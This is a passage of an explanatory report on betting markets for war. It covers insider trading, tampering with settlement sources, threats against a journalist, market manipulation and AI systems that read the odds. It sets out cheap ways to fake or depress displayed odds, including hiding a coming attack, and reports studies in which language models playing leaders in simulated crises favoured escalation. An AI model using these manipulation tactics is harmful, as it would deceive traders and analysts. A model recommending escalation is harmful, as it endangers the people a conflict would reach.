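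Bell's scheme is funded by people who want the death and are happy to pay for it, so the potential reward does not shrink as the killer's intentions become clear. In an ordinary event market, someone who sells Yes shares in an attack normally expects that it won't happen, and stops selling if he suspects that the buyer can bring it about. The payoff test is therefore less reassuring for a scheme like Bell's. A rich sponsor could create a similar reward on an ordinary platform by betting heavily against an event that he secretly wanted.

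No one has publicly traced a killing to such a market, but contracts on the fall of a leader can pay out on his death. Polymarket's contracts on Khamenei did. Kalshi's rule was to settle at the last price before his death, which removed most of the reward for killing him. Macey and Enriques think a bet on a biological attack should not exist but one on regime change in Iran "seems unproblematic". The Iran bet seems problematic under their own definition, because a few people in Washington and Jerusalem had the power to bring about much of that change.

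### Altering the map and threatening the reporter

Changing the evidence that settles a contract can be far easier than changing the event. Polymarket has settled many bets on the war in Ukraine using maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation in Washington that tracks front lines. In November 2025 the institute's map briefly showed a Russian advance at Myrnohrad, a town in eastern Ukraine that Russian forces had not taken. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* reports that a bet on the town paid out and the advance then disappeared from the map.

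The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that somebody made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15 to 16 November, Washington time. 404 Media reports that the payout came at about 10:48 UTC on 15 November, before that night began. The two accounts would be consistent if the payout came on the 16th.

People had put $1.3 million into the market, and some stood to make a profit of 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. A share must therefore have cost about 0.3 cents, so $1,000 would have bought roughly 330,000 shares, if that many were for sale. On 18 November, the day after its statement, the institute removed a researcher's name from its website, and a source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. But no published evidence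 shows that he had placed a bet or taken money from someone who had.

The contract's design made tampering unusually easy. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohrad by November 21*, a contract on an intersection in the town, would pay if the map shaded any part of the intersection red, even if Russia later lost control, so one false mark could be enough to trigger a payout. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture all of Myrnohrad by November 30* had a note that temporary errors in the map would not count. The institute began marking on the map when edits were in progress. It also objected to the use of its maps for betting, but it has no obvious way to prevent this. Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025) describes a similar complaint by a Ukrainian mapping project.

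*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) describes how bettors threatened its author in March 2026 to try to make him change a news report. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, had reported that an Iranian missile landed in open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March and hurt nobody. People had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded missiles that Israel intercepted. Those who had bet on No therefore wanted him to write that only fragments of an intercepted missile had fallen.

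The first messages were polite requests for a correction. Then somebody circulated a fabricated email in which Fabian appeared to agree that Israel had intercepted the missile. A bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change the story. Finally, a man calling himself Haim wrote to Fabian that he would make Haim's group lose $900,000 and that they would spend at least as much "to finish you". He mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood and family, and gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie".

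Fabian went to the police and did not change the report. The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), and Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities. Israel National News reports that Fabian admitted he had briefly wondered whether to change the wording because it hardly mattered. The evidence used to settle bets is an attractive target because a few words that nobody else cared about could decide who received millions of dollars.

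A military spokesman who announces whether air defences stopped a missile could also influence the outcome of a bet. He could describe an impact as falling debris and believe that the distinction was unimportant. There is no known case of a spokesman doing this to win a bet, but he would need much less power than a planner or a president, and could do it without anyone's approval.

### Oil trades before presidential announcements

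Officials who wanted to profit from decisions on war could have used the oil and stock futures markets, which are much larger than Polymarket. Early on 23 March 2026, traders sold contracts for at least 6 million barrels of oil and more than $2 billion in stock index futures within two minutes, according to Anadolu's *US market regulator appointee halted probe into oil trading* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. About 15 minutes later, Trump announced that he was dropping a threat to strike Iranian energy plants, and the price of oil fell by up to 14%. On 7 April, traders bet about $950 million on a fall in oil prices hours before he announced a ceasefire, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Whitehouse published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Reuters' *Oil-Price Bets Ahead of Iran War News Totalled $7 Billion* (2026) gives the total for well-timed bets across several exchanges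 in March and April.

The senators put the oil trades of 23 March at about $500 million, which is the value of the oil in the contracts, not what traders paid or earned. A position of that size would have gained up to $70 million if held through the whole fall in price, more than 170 times Van Dyke's alleged profit on the Maduro contract. A president or senior adviser willing to time an announcement for money would therefore gain far more from oil than from an event contract. For a soldier with $35,000 and advance knowledge of a raid, the event contract is more attractive because it pays on the raid itself, whatever happens to the price of oil.

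The trades are not evidence that anyone changed an announcement. Somebody who had seen a draft could have made the same profit without influencing it, and the public does not know who the traders were. Sen, Prentice and Shah (2026) report in *US probes suspicious oil trades made before Trump Iran pivots, source says* that the CFTC asked the exchanges for data identifying them. Anadolu reports that the agency's analysts identified participants in the March trades and referred the matter for enforcement, but that an adviser to CFTC chairman Michael Selig ordered a supervisor to retract the referral. Turner (2026) reports in *Michael Selig says Cftc Enforcement Division Oil Inquiry examined 6 million barrels* that Selig has since said the enforcement division is examining the trades.

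What happens to such inquiries affects the payoff test, because officials who expect no investigation have less to fear. A letter from Senator Warnock's office (2026) also cites reports of staff cuts in the CFTC's enforcement division, including high turnover in its Chicago office.

### Whether a bet has changed a military decision

No published evidence shows that a government or an officer ordered, moved or cancelled a military operation because of a bet. Prosecutors do not allege that Van Dyke altered the raid, and the Israeli indictment concerns using secret plans to place bets.

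A strike date that suits bettors is weak evidence that someone chose it for profit. The attack on Iran came on the last day of a contract that had attracted nearly $90 million in trading, but that contract belonged to a series with 63 deadlines, so many other dates would also have matched one. A planner who moved a strike by a day to win a bet would be hard to detect, because commanders change dates for many ordinary reasons. Investigators would probably have to find the bet before they had any reason to question the date.

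## How analysts and newsrooms read the odds

Most people who see the odds on a war have not bet on it. They find the odds in a newspaper, a risk briefing or a military journal and read them as a forecast. According to War on the Rocks (2026), journalists, analysts and even policymakers increasingly cite the odds as leading indicators, or signs that change before an event happens. Whether the odds deserve that trust depends partly on the contract, because an attack can look likely from one contract's price and unlikely from another's on the same day.

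### Who uses the odds

The US Army's *Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin* published "The Market Knows Best," by Stephen Ferris and Raymond Ferris, in its July to December 2025 issue. Fan and colleagues report that the article proposed using Polymarket's odds as leading indicators of security threats, and The Preamble's *A Casino for Military Intelligence* describes it as advocating the use of Polymarket data in national security threat assessments. The article does not set Army policy. The two writers appear to be a retired Navy commander and an Army captain, who under the same names also wrote about simulating enemy commanders with AI for a publication of the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade (2026).

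Intelligence officers have long watched for signs that tend to precede an attack, such as massing troops, a surge in encrypted messages or departing diplomats, a practice they call indications and warning. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Precision-Guided Predictions* argues that governments had a monopoly on the most sensitive signs until betting platforms let people with inside knowledge bet. It calls the market a "high-fidelity sensor". The trading data don't support that description for strikes, since the main contract on a strike typically cost only 32 cents a day before the news. The sensor also depends on leaks, so it would work worst against a country that keeps its secrets well.

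On 7 January 2026, four days after the raid on Caracas, Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) announced that live Polymarket data would appear in the Wall Street Journal, Barron's, MarketWatch and Investor's Business Daily. Reuters' *Dow Jones signs deal with Polymarket to add prediction data across outlets* (2026) reports that the features would include a company earnings calendar showing the expectations implied by prices. An earnings calendar is a safer use of the odds than a page on war, because companies report on known dates and readers can check many forecasts every quarter. James (2026), in *Polymarket Data To Be On Dow Jones' The Wall Street Journal*, compares the deal with Kalshi's partnership with CNN and Google's arrangements with both platforms.

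Newsrooms mention a market more often in the days after a large price move, according to a 2026 study by Ibrahim and Zaki that Fan and colleagues cite. A jump like the one in January, which no strike followed, is therefore likely to get much more attention than a contract that stays at 7 cents until the night of an attack.

A newspaper can also influence the odds it displays, because many contracts settle based on news reports. The bettors who threatened Emanuel Fabian knew this. An article on journalism ethics from Santa Clara University warns that well-sourced reporters often cover the events people bet on, which gives manipulators a reason to approach them.

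Risk managers are another intended audience. *Prediction Markets: How Sure Is the Bet?* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026), an article for a professional association of risk managers, reports that promoters offer the odds as "crowd wisdom" for business planning, economic analysis and risk management. The largest institutional backer is Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, which committed up to $2 billion to Polymarket.

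Some analysts who work from public information already follow war contracts regularly. In October 2025, eleven weeks before the raid, Kevin Stott reported in his newsletter that Polymarket traders expected a conflict over Venezuela. In November he reported that they thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 was unlikely. The odds suit such forecasts fairly well, because the forecasts concern whether something will happen rather than on which day.

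Lawfare compares the odds with older indirect clues such as the Pentagon Pizza Tracker, whose followers treat a surge in late-night deliveries as a sign of military action. An analyst who combines the odds with other clues could end up counting the same evidence twice, because traders also look at pizza orders, satellite photographs and the positions of aircraft carriers.

### Intelligence agencies and trained forecasters

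Supporters of prediction markets sometimes point to Iraq. Defense One's *This Is How America's Spies Could Find the Next National Security Threat* (2014) credits TradeSports users with forecasting in early 2003 that searchers were very unlikely to find weapons of mass destruction there, when the CIA still assessed that the weapons existed. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in their 2004 survey of prediction markets, cited the same subject as an example of poor public information misleading traders along with everyone else. The two sources describe the case so differently that it cannot show whether markets beat intelligence agencies, and it is only one case.

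A better test came from a prediction market that US intelligence agencies ran on a classified network. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared its forecasts with those in the agencies' ordinary reports and found the market more accurate. Because the reports did not give a probability for each question, five analysts who had not written them estimated the probabilities they implied.

*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) disputes the result. The five analysts had also made their own forecasts, which were as accurate as the market's before they read the reports and slightly more accurate afterward. The probabilities they inferred from the reports closely matched their own opinions, so the study may have measured the analysts' judgment more than the accuracy of the reports.

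The agencies did not make crowd forecasts a regular part of their reporting. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed people about the reasons, and 48% cited how well they thought the method worked as an important factor. Only 8% cited ease of use and a lack of transparency. Samotin and her colleagues think such forecasts should complement traditional analysis, not replace it.

Running a good market inside an agency is also difficult. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that a market works by drawing on what people at different desks know, while secrecy rules are meant to stop them from sharing it. Staff cannot bet real money, and the institute cites evidence that markets outside sport are more accurate when traders do.

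Trained forecasters offer an alternative to betting markets. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament on world events from 2011 to 2015. One team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some volunteers to trade in a market and others to state probabilities directly. The researchers averaged the stated probabilities, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. They then moved the average further from 50%, because the average tends to be too cautious when each forecaster has only part of the relevant information.

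The market was about 12% less accurate than these combined forecasts. In another test, traders had to state a probability before every order. Their combined probabilities were at least as accurate as the market's prices, and using both was better than using the prices alone.

Those markets used play money, and their traders were unlikely to know military secrets, so the results don't show that trained forecasters would beat Polymarket in the hours before a raid. But they are a good reason to consult forecasters on whether a war is likely within a year, because much of the evidence on that question is public.

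### Accuracy and missed events

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate one month before settlement. It counted a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of the Yes/No markets settled on Polymarket by September 2026 ended in No, so a person who always predicted No would have been right 74% of the time.

Suppose 100 markets settle in these proportions, 74 as No and 26 as Yes, and prices are wrong in about 10. If all 10 mistakes concern events that happened, an analyst relying on the prices would have expected only 16 of the 26. If all 10 concern events that did not happen, the analyst would have expected all 26. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to an analyst trying to avoid a surprise attack.

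Analysts should therefore also ask for recall, the share of actual events that prices warned of, and precision, the share of warnings that were followed by the event. Fan and colleagues want platforms to publish recall alongside accuracy. The Atlas Institute (2026), which argues for using the odds in intelligence work, relies instead on advertised accuracy of 91.1% a month before settlement and 95.2% four hours before.

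The Atlas Institute proposes judging the odds by Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic writing. The directive assigns words to ranges of probability, such as "very unlikely" for 5 to 20% and "likely" for 55 to 80%. A week before the attack on Iran, an analyst following the odds could have called a strike by the end of March "likely". A day before the attack, with the February contract at 7 cents, the same analyst would have called a strike by the end of February "very unlikely".

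### Reading one contract or the whole ladder

A contract's price reflects the chance of an event at any time before the deadline, but people often read it as a warning about the next few days. Suppose an analyst on 21 February wants to know the chance of a strike by 7 March, and the nearest contracts have deadlines of 28 February, at 20 cents, and 31 March, at 63 cents. The March price implies a 63% chance, but that includes the chance of a strike in the last three weeks of March.

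The two prices together give a better estimate. They imply an 80% chance of no strike by 28 February and a 37% chance of none by 31 March, which is 31 days later. If the risk is the same on each of those days, then:

chance of a strike by 7 March = 1 − 0.80 × (0.37 ÷ 0.80)^(7 ÷ 31) ≈ 0.33

Fan and colleagues tested both methods on their 12,573 daily forecasts. They counted a probability of 50% or more as a warning that the event would happen within seven days. The single contract was the one with the first deadline at least seven days away. An event followed within seven days of 494 forecasts. The recall and precision they report imply roughly these results:

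| | Single contract | Whole ladder | Never warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 892 | 209 | 0 |
| Correct warnings | 215 | 93 | 0 |
| False alarms | 677 | 116 | 0 |
| Missed events | 279 | 401 | 494 |
| Recall | 43.5% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Precision | 24.1% | 44.5% | none |
| Overall accuracy | 92.4% | 95.9% | 96.1% |

Never issuing a warning is the most accurate method but also the least useful, because it catches no events. The single contract caught more than twice as many events as the ladder, but three out of four of its warnings were false. Each day is counted separately, so one strike can add several missed events if no warning came in the week before it.

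Fan and colleagues also measured the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0, so lower scores are better. The single contract scored 0.062 and the ladder 0.033. Forecasting the average rate of events, 3.9%, every day would have scored about 0.038, which is better than the single contract and only slightly worse than the ladder. That forecast would have required knowing the average rate in advance, but beating it is still a low standard for a warning system.

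Part of the problem is the 50% threshold, which suits few real decisions. Suppose an aid organisation could move its staff out of a city for a week for $50,000, and that doing so would avoid harm it values at $1 million if a strike came. Moving them is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike is above 5%. A newspaper should require a much higher probability before printing "War imminent".

When Fan and colleagues set the thresholds so that the ladder and the single contract each caught half of the events, 26.5% of the ladder's warnings were correct, compared with 21.1% of the single contract's. The ladder gave about 240 fewer false alarms. A machine-learning model they trained on other ladders did no better than the simple ladder calculation, which any reader can do from the prices on Polymarket's page.

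### Wording, thin trading and wash trades

Before looking at the price, an analyst should read what has to happen for the contract to pay out. Fan and colleagues applied the contracts' terms strictly when they dated events. A report that Iran had launched missiles did not count if the contract required missiles to enter Israeli airspace, and a report that a deal was close did not count as an agreement. The contract on an American invasion of Venezuela settled as No despite the raid on Caracas, so the price of "invasion" could be low even if traders expected a raid.

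A price also means little if hardly anyone is trading. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, the time of the last trade and the amount of money needed to move the price by a few cents help to show whether it reflects a real market. Fan and colleagues included a contract in a ladder only if it had traded in the previous three days, and ignored trades worth less than a dollar.

They also removed wash trades, which can move a price even though nobody ends up holding more or fewer shares. The method, which Columbia researchers developed, gives each account a starting score equal to the share of its trading in markets where it closed its position. It then repeatedly updates the score:

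new score = ½ × (starting score + average score of the accounts it traded with)

An account's average gives more weight to the accounts it traded more shares with. Two accounts that trade only with each other and always end up with no shares both keep a score of 1. An honest day trader who also closes every position, but trades with people whose scores average 0.2, would get 0.6. The method treats accounts that score above a certain threshold as suspicious, and it counts a trade as a wash trade if both sides are suspicious or if an account trades with itself.

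Even genuine trades may not be independent, because some traders copy suspected insiders. If ten wallets buy because they saw one new wallet buy, the eleven purchases give an analyst only one piece of evidence.

### What it costs to move a price

It can cost very little to move the displayed odds in a new contract. If nobody else has made an offer, one person could bid 58 cents each for 100 Yes shares and 38 cents each for 100 No shares. A bid of 38 cents for No amounts to an offer to sell Yes at 62 cents, so the site would show 60%, the midpoint between 58 and 62. The two bids would tie up $96, and the person would pay nothing unless somebody accepted one of them. A screenshot would look much the same as one from a busy market.

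Moving the price costs far more in a busy contract. If buying 100,000 shares raises the price by one cent, roughly the rate before the raid on Caracas, lifting it from 7 cents to 50 takes 4.3 million shares and about $1.2 million. To hold it there, the manipulator must keep buying from everyone who thinks the price is too high. If no strike comes, he loses whatever he can't recover by selling early.

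Other contracts on the same ladder limit how far a trader can push up one price. Suppose he raises the 28 February contract from 20 cents to 80 while the 31 March contract stays at 63. Another trader could then buy No for February at 20 cents and Yes for March at 63. The pair costs 83 cents and pays at least a dollar whatever happens, so traders would keep buying it until it cost about a dollar. Fan and colleagues found a later deadline priced more than two cents below an earlier one on only 0.6% of the daily ladders they examined.

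The ladder does not protect in the same way against someone pushing a near price down. A government that wanted to hide a coming attack could lower the February contract from 20 cents to 7 by buying about 1.3 million No shares for around $1.1 million. It would lose the money when it attacked, but the prices would still be consistent with each other, and the fall would look like the usual decline of a contract nearing its deadline.

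Past attempts at manipulation have often moved prices only briefly. In 2004 an anonymous trader on TradeSports sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell to zero, but it soon returned to its earlier level. But much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate or hard to manipulate comes from small experiments or from platforms with strict limits on bets, such as PredictIt, which allowed $3,500 per person in each market in 2025. In 2024 a French trader temporarily raised Donald Trump's odds on Polymarket by betting $45 million on him, though Trump won and the trader may simply have been right.

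Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market on an election to find out how long a rich trader with a mistaken view could distort the price. In each round, every simulated bettor gets a noisy signal of the true state of public opinion and updates his estimate:

new estimate = (1 − *s*) × latest signal + *s* × old estimate

Here *s* measures how stubborn the bettor is. He then buys or sells according to his estimate, his budget and his attitude to risk, and the price rises if buyers outnumber sellers. The average value of *s* was 0.3. At that value, a bettor whose estimate is 20 percentage points too high would on average be 6 points too high after one round and about 2 points too high after two rounds. With *s* at 0.9, he would need seven rounds to halve his error.

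The rich trader could move the price only temporarily, and the market corrected itself quickly across a wide range of settings. The size of the distortion depended on his share of the market's money multiplied by how wrong he was. A trader with 20% of the money who overvalued the contract by 15 cents would have about the same effect as one with 10% who overvalued it by 30 cents. Distortions were larger and lasted longer when other bettors learned slowly or followed the price instead of their own information.

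A market on a secret strike may correct itself more slowly than the simulated election market. Ordinary traders can see ships and troops, but they get no regular signal of whether a president has given the order. They also have reason to copy a sudden large purchase, because it might come from an insider. A manipulator could exploit this by opening a new wallet, betting heavily on a single date and letting copiers pay for most of the price rise.

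## AI systems that take in market odds

Some computer programs turn betting odds on war into alerts, forecasts or trades before anyone has looked at the odds. At least one public dashboard does this, as do bots that appear to copy the trades of suspected insiders. Research programs such as CausalAlpha collect the odds but have not yet tested what the odds add. Some writers think armed forces should use them too, but no known public document shows that an army or intelligence agency feeds betting odds into its software.

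### Dashboards and copying bots

World Monitor displays conflicts, military flights, ships and news on a world map. Elie Habib, a co-founder of the music-streaming company Anghami, built the first version in a few days in January 2026. The site now claims more than two million users. Several similar sites became popular after war broke out in the Middle East. Oman Observer's *AI war dashboards give users a God's eye view* calls them "info-rich but not always reliable". More than 3,200 people were watching one of them when it passed on unconfirmed reports of a drone strike on Dubai.

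According to World Monitor's *Data Sources*, the site collects Polymarket contracts on politics and war and keeps each price for five minutes before fetching a new one. It accepts contracts that have more than $50,000 in trading or a price well away from 50%, so a contract that hardly anybody trades can pass if its price is extreme.

World Monitor issues an alert called "Prediction Leading" when a price moves by at least 5% while there is little news on the subject, according to its *Signal Intelligence*. The site tells users that traders may have learned something early.

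The alert is probably least useful in a crisis that already gets heavy news coverage. The price of the 28 February contract on Iran rose from 7 to 17 cents shortly before the attack, but Iran was already prominent in the news, so the rise might not have triggered an alert. Alerts are more likely in conflicts that journalists neglect. Few people bet on those, so one gambler can move the price by 5%. The site could also miss a brief jump like the one on the evening before Maduro's capture, because it does not check prices continuously.

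World Monitor also estimates the probability of violence. World Monitor's *AI Forecasts* describes fixed rules that produce a first estimate. A conflict zone with 10 recorded violent events gets 35%, for example, and one with 100 gets 85%. If the program finds a matching event contract, it calculates:

forecast = 0.4 × contract price + 0.6 × first estimate

A language model then writes a scenario to go with the forecast, but it does not choose the number.

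The result depends on which contract the program matches. Suppose that on 21 February its first estimate of a clash between the United States and Iran was 30%. Combining that with the 28 February contract, at 20 cents, would give a forecast of 26%, while combining it with the 31 December contract, at 75 cents, would give 48%. The extra 22 points come entirely from the ten months after February, yet the site shows projections for the next 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days.

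Nobody knows whether adding the odds makes these forecasts better. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib (2026) published accuracy figures for 32 forecasts in July but declared the figures unreliable in October. An audit had found that the software recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored some on a later probability than the one first published.

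Trading bots, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's term for wallets that seem to be at least partly automated, react to the betting itself. Two traders followed a suspected insider before the American attack on Iran in June 2025, and one of them was a bot that staked $200,000, according to Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*. Bots and large traders also placed a flurry of similar bets before the attack of February 2026. The trading record does not show whether these bots use a language model or a simple rule like "copy any new wallet that bets more than $2,500".

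### CausalAlpha, step by step

In *CausalAlpha*, Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta (2026) try to measure how reports of war and political trouble relate to financial markets. Their program, published in June, first collects messages from six Telegram channels, including those of Reuters, the BBC and the investigative group Bellingcat. It gathered 19,543 messages between April 2025 and April 2026, most of them about conflict and many about Ukraine.

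The program then searches the messages for keywords in five categories: conflict, political instability, energy, trade and finance. For each category and day it calculates:

indicator = 100 × messages containing the category's keywords ÷ all messages

It averages this figure over the last seven days. These indicators measure how much people are talking about a subject, not the level of risk. The conflict keywords include "ceasefire" as well as "missile", so news of a peace agreement can raise the conflict indicator. Averaging also makes the indicator slower to respond. If the share of conflict messages jumped from a steady 50% to 85% in one day, the indicator would rise only to 55%.

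Next, the program compares the indicators with 16 financial series, such as the prices of oil, gold, government bonds and shares in energy companies. It uses the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of series. The algorithm removes a link if the two series are unrelated after accounting for other series, then tries to work out the direction of the remaining links.

Coverage of politics and energy seemed to drive coverage of conflict, but the evidence was weak. When Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta repeated the analysis on 500 resampled datasets, these two links appeared in only about 33% and 25% of them. A link between conflict coverage and energy shares reversed direction when they changed the statistical threshold. In a separate test, the news indicators explained less than 5% of the uncertainty in forecasts of oil, gold, American shares and expected market volatility. With 267 days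 of data, a small effect would have been hard to detect.

The last step adds Polymarket. Once a day, the program records the prices, trading volumes and price changes of selected contracts that have:

- at least $250,000 in trading over the previous 24 hours;
- a gap of less than 5 cents between the highest bid and the lowest ask;
- at least 14 days left before settlement.

The volume rule partly protects against cheap manipulation. Two bids that tie up $96 can make a new contract show 60%. Because the gap between them is only 4 cents, they would pass the second rule, but they would fail the volume rule. A manipulator could still create volume by trading with himself.

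The 14-day rule removes the contracts with the nearest deadlines, which would be most useful for predicting the date of an attack. Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta cite the six accounts that made $1.2 million betting on Iran as a reason for their work. But those accounts bet mostly on the 28 February contract, which the program would have dropped in mid-February. Even without that rule, it could have missed their purchases in the last few hours, because it records prices only once a day.

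Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta suspect that information passes from news reports to event markets and then to asset prices, so CausalAlpha collects the odds automatically. They had not yet reported a test of this, or of whether the odds move before the Telegram channels do. CausalAlpha has not shown that the odds improve forecasts of war or prices. ForesightFlow, Nechepurenko's unfinished system for detecting insiders, is at a similar stage and would also draw on GDELT, a database of world news.

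### Conflict forecasts that do without prices

Researchers had built automated systems to warn of war long before Polymarket existed. Most early-warning systems combine data on geography, population and the economy with a record of past violence in and around each place, as *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) explains. One of the best known is ViEWS, which Håvard Hegre and colleagues at Uppsala University introduced in 2019. It makes monthly forecasts of political violence up to three years ahead, for countries and smaller areas within them.

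Past violence helps predict where fighting will continue, but it is of little use for predicting war in a country that has long been at peace. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh tried to reduce this problem in their 2018 article *Reading Between the Lines*, which used machine learning to sort newspaper text into topics. They predicted the start of conflict from changes in the topics within each country, so that the model would not just pick out countries with a violent past. In later work they called predicting war in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem", because such wars are so rare that even a good model produces many false alarms.

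Event markets don't solve this problem either, since their prices are least useful in conflicts that look quiet. ViEWS can estimate the risk in a country that has no betting contract, and traders can't move its forecast by placing bets. But its forecasts are monthly, so they can't help predict the night of an air raid. The two kinds of forecast serve different purposes, so an analyst could sensibly use both.

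### Language models that see the price

General-purpose language models can also make forecasts, and researchers have tested whether showing them the market price helps. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents independently search the news, and each estimates a probability. Another agent looks for disagreements between them and runs more searches to resolve these. A statistical correction then moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to it.

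This last step could matter a great deal when forecasting war. A model whose forecasts drift towards 50% will often underestimate likely events and overestimate unlikely ones. Without correction, it might put a strike that has a 5% chance at 15% or 20%, and raise a false alarm.

Alur and colleagues tested parts of the system on questions from public prediction markets. The table gives the average squared error, or Brier score, for which lower is better:

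| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.116 |
| Language model and market price | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | 0.096 |
| Language model and news search | 0.085 |
| Language model, news search and market price | 0.075 |

Seeing the market price helped the model, but without a news search its forecasts were still less accurate than the price itself. An older forecasting system that also saw the price scored 0.109 on the same questions, again worse than the price alone. The AI system added information beyond the price only when it could search for news.

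On Alur and colleagues' 1,610 harder questions from busy markets, the market price was more accurate than the full AI system, scoring 0.111 against 0.126 (lower is better). A combination of the two did best, at 0.106, with about two thirds of the weight on the price. World Monitor gives the price 40% of the weight. The best weight for questions about war may be different, since Alur and colleagues' questions covered many subjects.

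In *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), a language model predicted which words company executives would use on calls with investors by starting from the market price and revising it after reading relevant text. A cautious mixture of the original price and the model's revision was consistently more accurate than the price alone. The method probably works better for these calls than for secret attacks, because executives speak publicly every quarter and leave plenty of text to learn from.

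Other experiments let language models trade. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) gives them recent news and the price history of Polymarket contracts, including one on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. Several tests suggest that ordinary models were poor traders:

- *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tested a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, on past Kalshi markets about bitcoin, the weather and American football. It lost 2.77%, while a trader that acted at random lost 0.13%. A simple rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average gained 1.67%.
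- *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave larger models real money from 9 February to 9 March 2026. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi. Their results on Polymarket were strikingly different, so the choice of platform and contracts seems to matter a lot.
- *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed thousands of agents trading cryptocurrencies, including 3,505 that used their owners' money for three weeks. It found no sign that they could predict which way prices would move.

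Stronger models have since replaced the ones in these tests and may trade better. But agents that trade badly could still affect a market on war. In Kyle's model of insider trading, insiders make more money when there are more random orders to hide their own. An AI agent that sells shares in a strike at 7 cents because the news looks calm would help a soldier who knows about the strike to profit. Its trades would also affect the price that other AI systems then treat as the opinion of a crowd.

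### Counting the same evidence twice

A system that reads both the odds and the news can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose it puts the chance of a strike at 5%, then sees a contract trading at 30 cents and raises its estimate to 30%. This multiplies the odds by about 8.1, from 5 to 95 (0.053) to 30 to 70 (0.429).

Several newspapers then report that the betting odds on a strike have risen to 30%. They have no other information, so the chance is still 30%. But if the system treats their stories as separate evidence, as strong as the price, it multiplies the odds by 8.1 again:

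0.429 × 8.1 ≈ 3.5
3.5 ÷ (1 + 3.5) ≈ 0.78

The system now estimates a 78% chance of an attack. If it then counts a Telegram post about the same price as a third piece of evidence, its estimate rises to about 97%.

A story should change the estimate if it contains something traders did not already know. Suppose one reporter has seen tanker aircraft leaving their base, and such departures are 1.5 times as common before a strike as at other times. If traders did not know about the aircraft, the odds should rise from 0.429 (a 30% chance) to 0.64 (39%). If they did know, the price already includes that information and the estimate should stay at 30%.

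World Monitor's *Predict What Happens Next* describes a panel that is exposed to this mistake. In it, a language model combines Polymarket odds, news, Telegram posts and military movements to suggest how a crisis might develop. World Monitor advises users to be more confident when the sources agree, because they are "independent signals". However, traders read the same news and Telegram channels, and journalists report the odds. An AI agent that consults both Polymarket and World Monitor's own forecast could count the market price twice, because that price makes up 40% of some of those forecasts.

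World Monitor's formula for its numerical forecasts is safer in this respect because it takes a weighted average, which can never be higher than the larger of its two inputs. With a first estimate of 5% and a price of 30 cents, it gives 15%. The forecast can still be wrong if the price is wrong.

One remedy is to use past forecasts to measure how much each source adds to the others, as Alur and colleagues did to set their two-thirds weight for the price. Another is to start from the price and revise it only for evidence that traders are unlikely to have seen. Both methods require the software to detect when an article is repeating the odds. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction market sites when they wanted their system to forecast without prices, but it could still have read the odds in a newspaper article.

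Agreement between several AI systems can be misleading because they may all be relying on the same market odds. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that systems using the same public prices may produce similar outputs at about the same time. The paper describes its strongest claims about such effects as speculative, and there is little research on how often this happens.

### Language models in simulated crises

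Forecasting an attack is different from deciding how to respond to one. Researchers have studied how language models make such decisions by giving them the role of an adviser or leader in an invented crisis.

Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 scenarios for their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025). Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A government that used such a model as an adviser might therefore get different advice about the same crisis if it changed supplier.

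In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of opposing states in a nuclear crisis. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to give way. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

These results are a reason for caution, but a model that plays a leader in a game may behave differently when it advises a real one and people check its work. Neither study was about betting odds. To test the effect of odds directly, researchers could give a model the same crisis briefing many times and change only the price of a strike contract, say from 7 cents to 70. If its advice changed sharply, they could add news stories that merely repeated the price and see whether the advice changed again.

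### Military and intelligence systems

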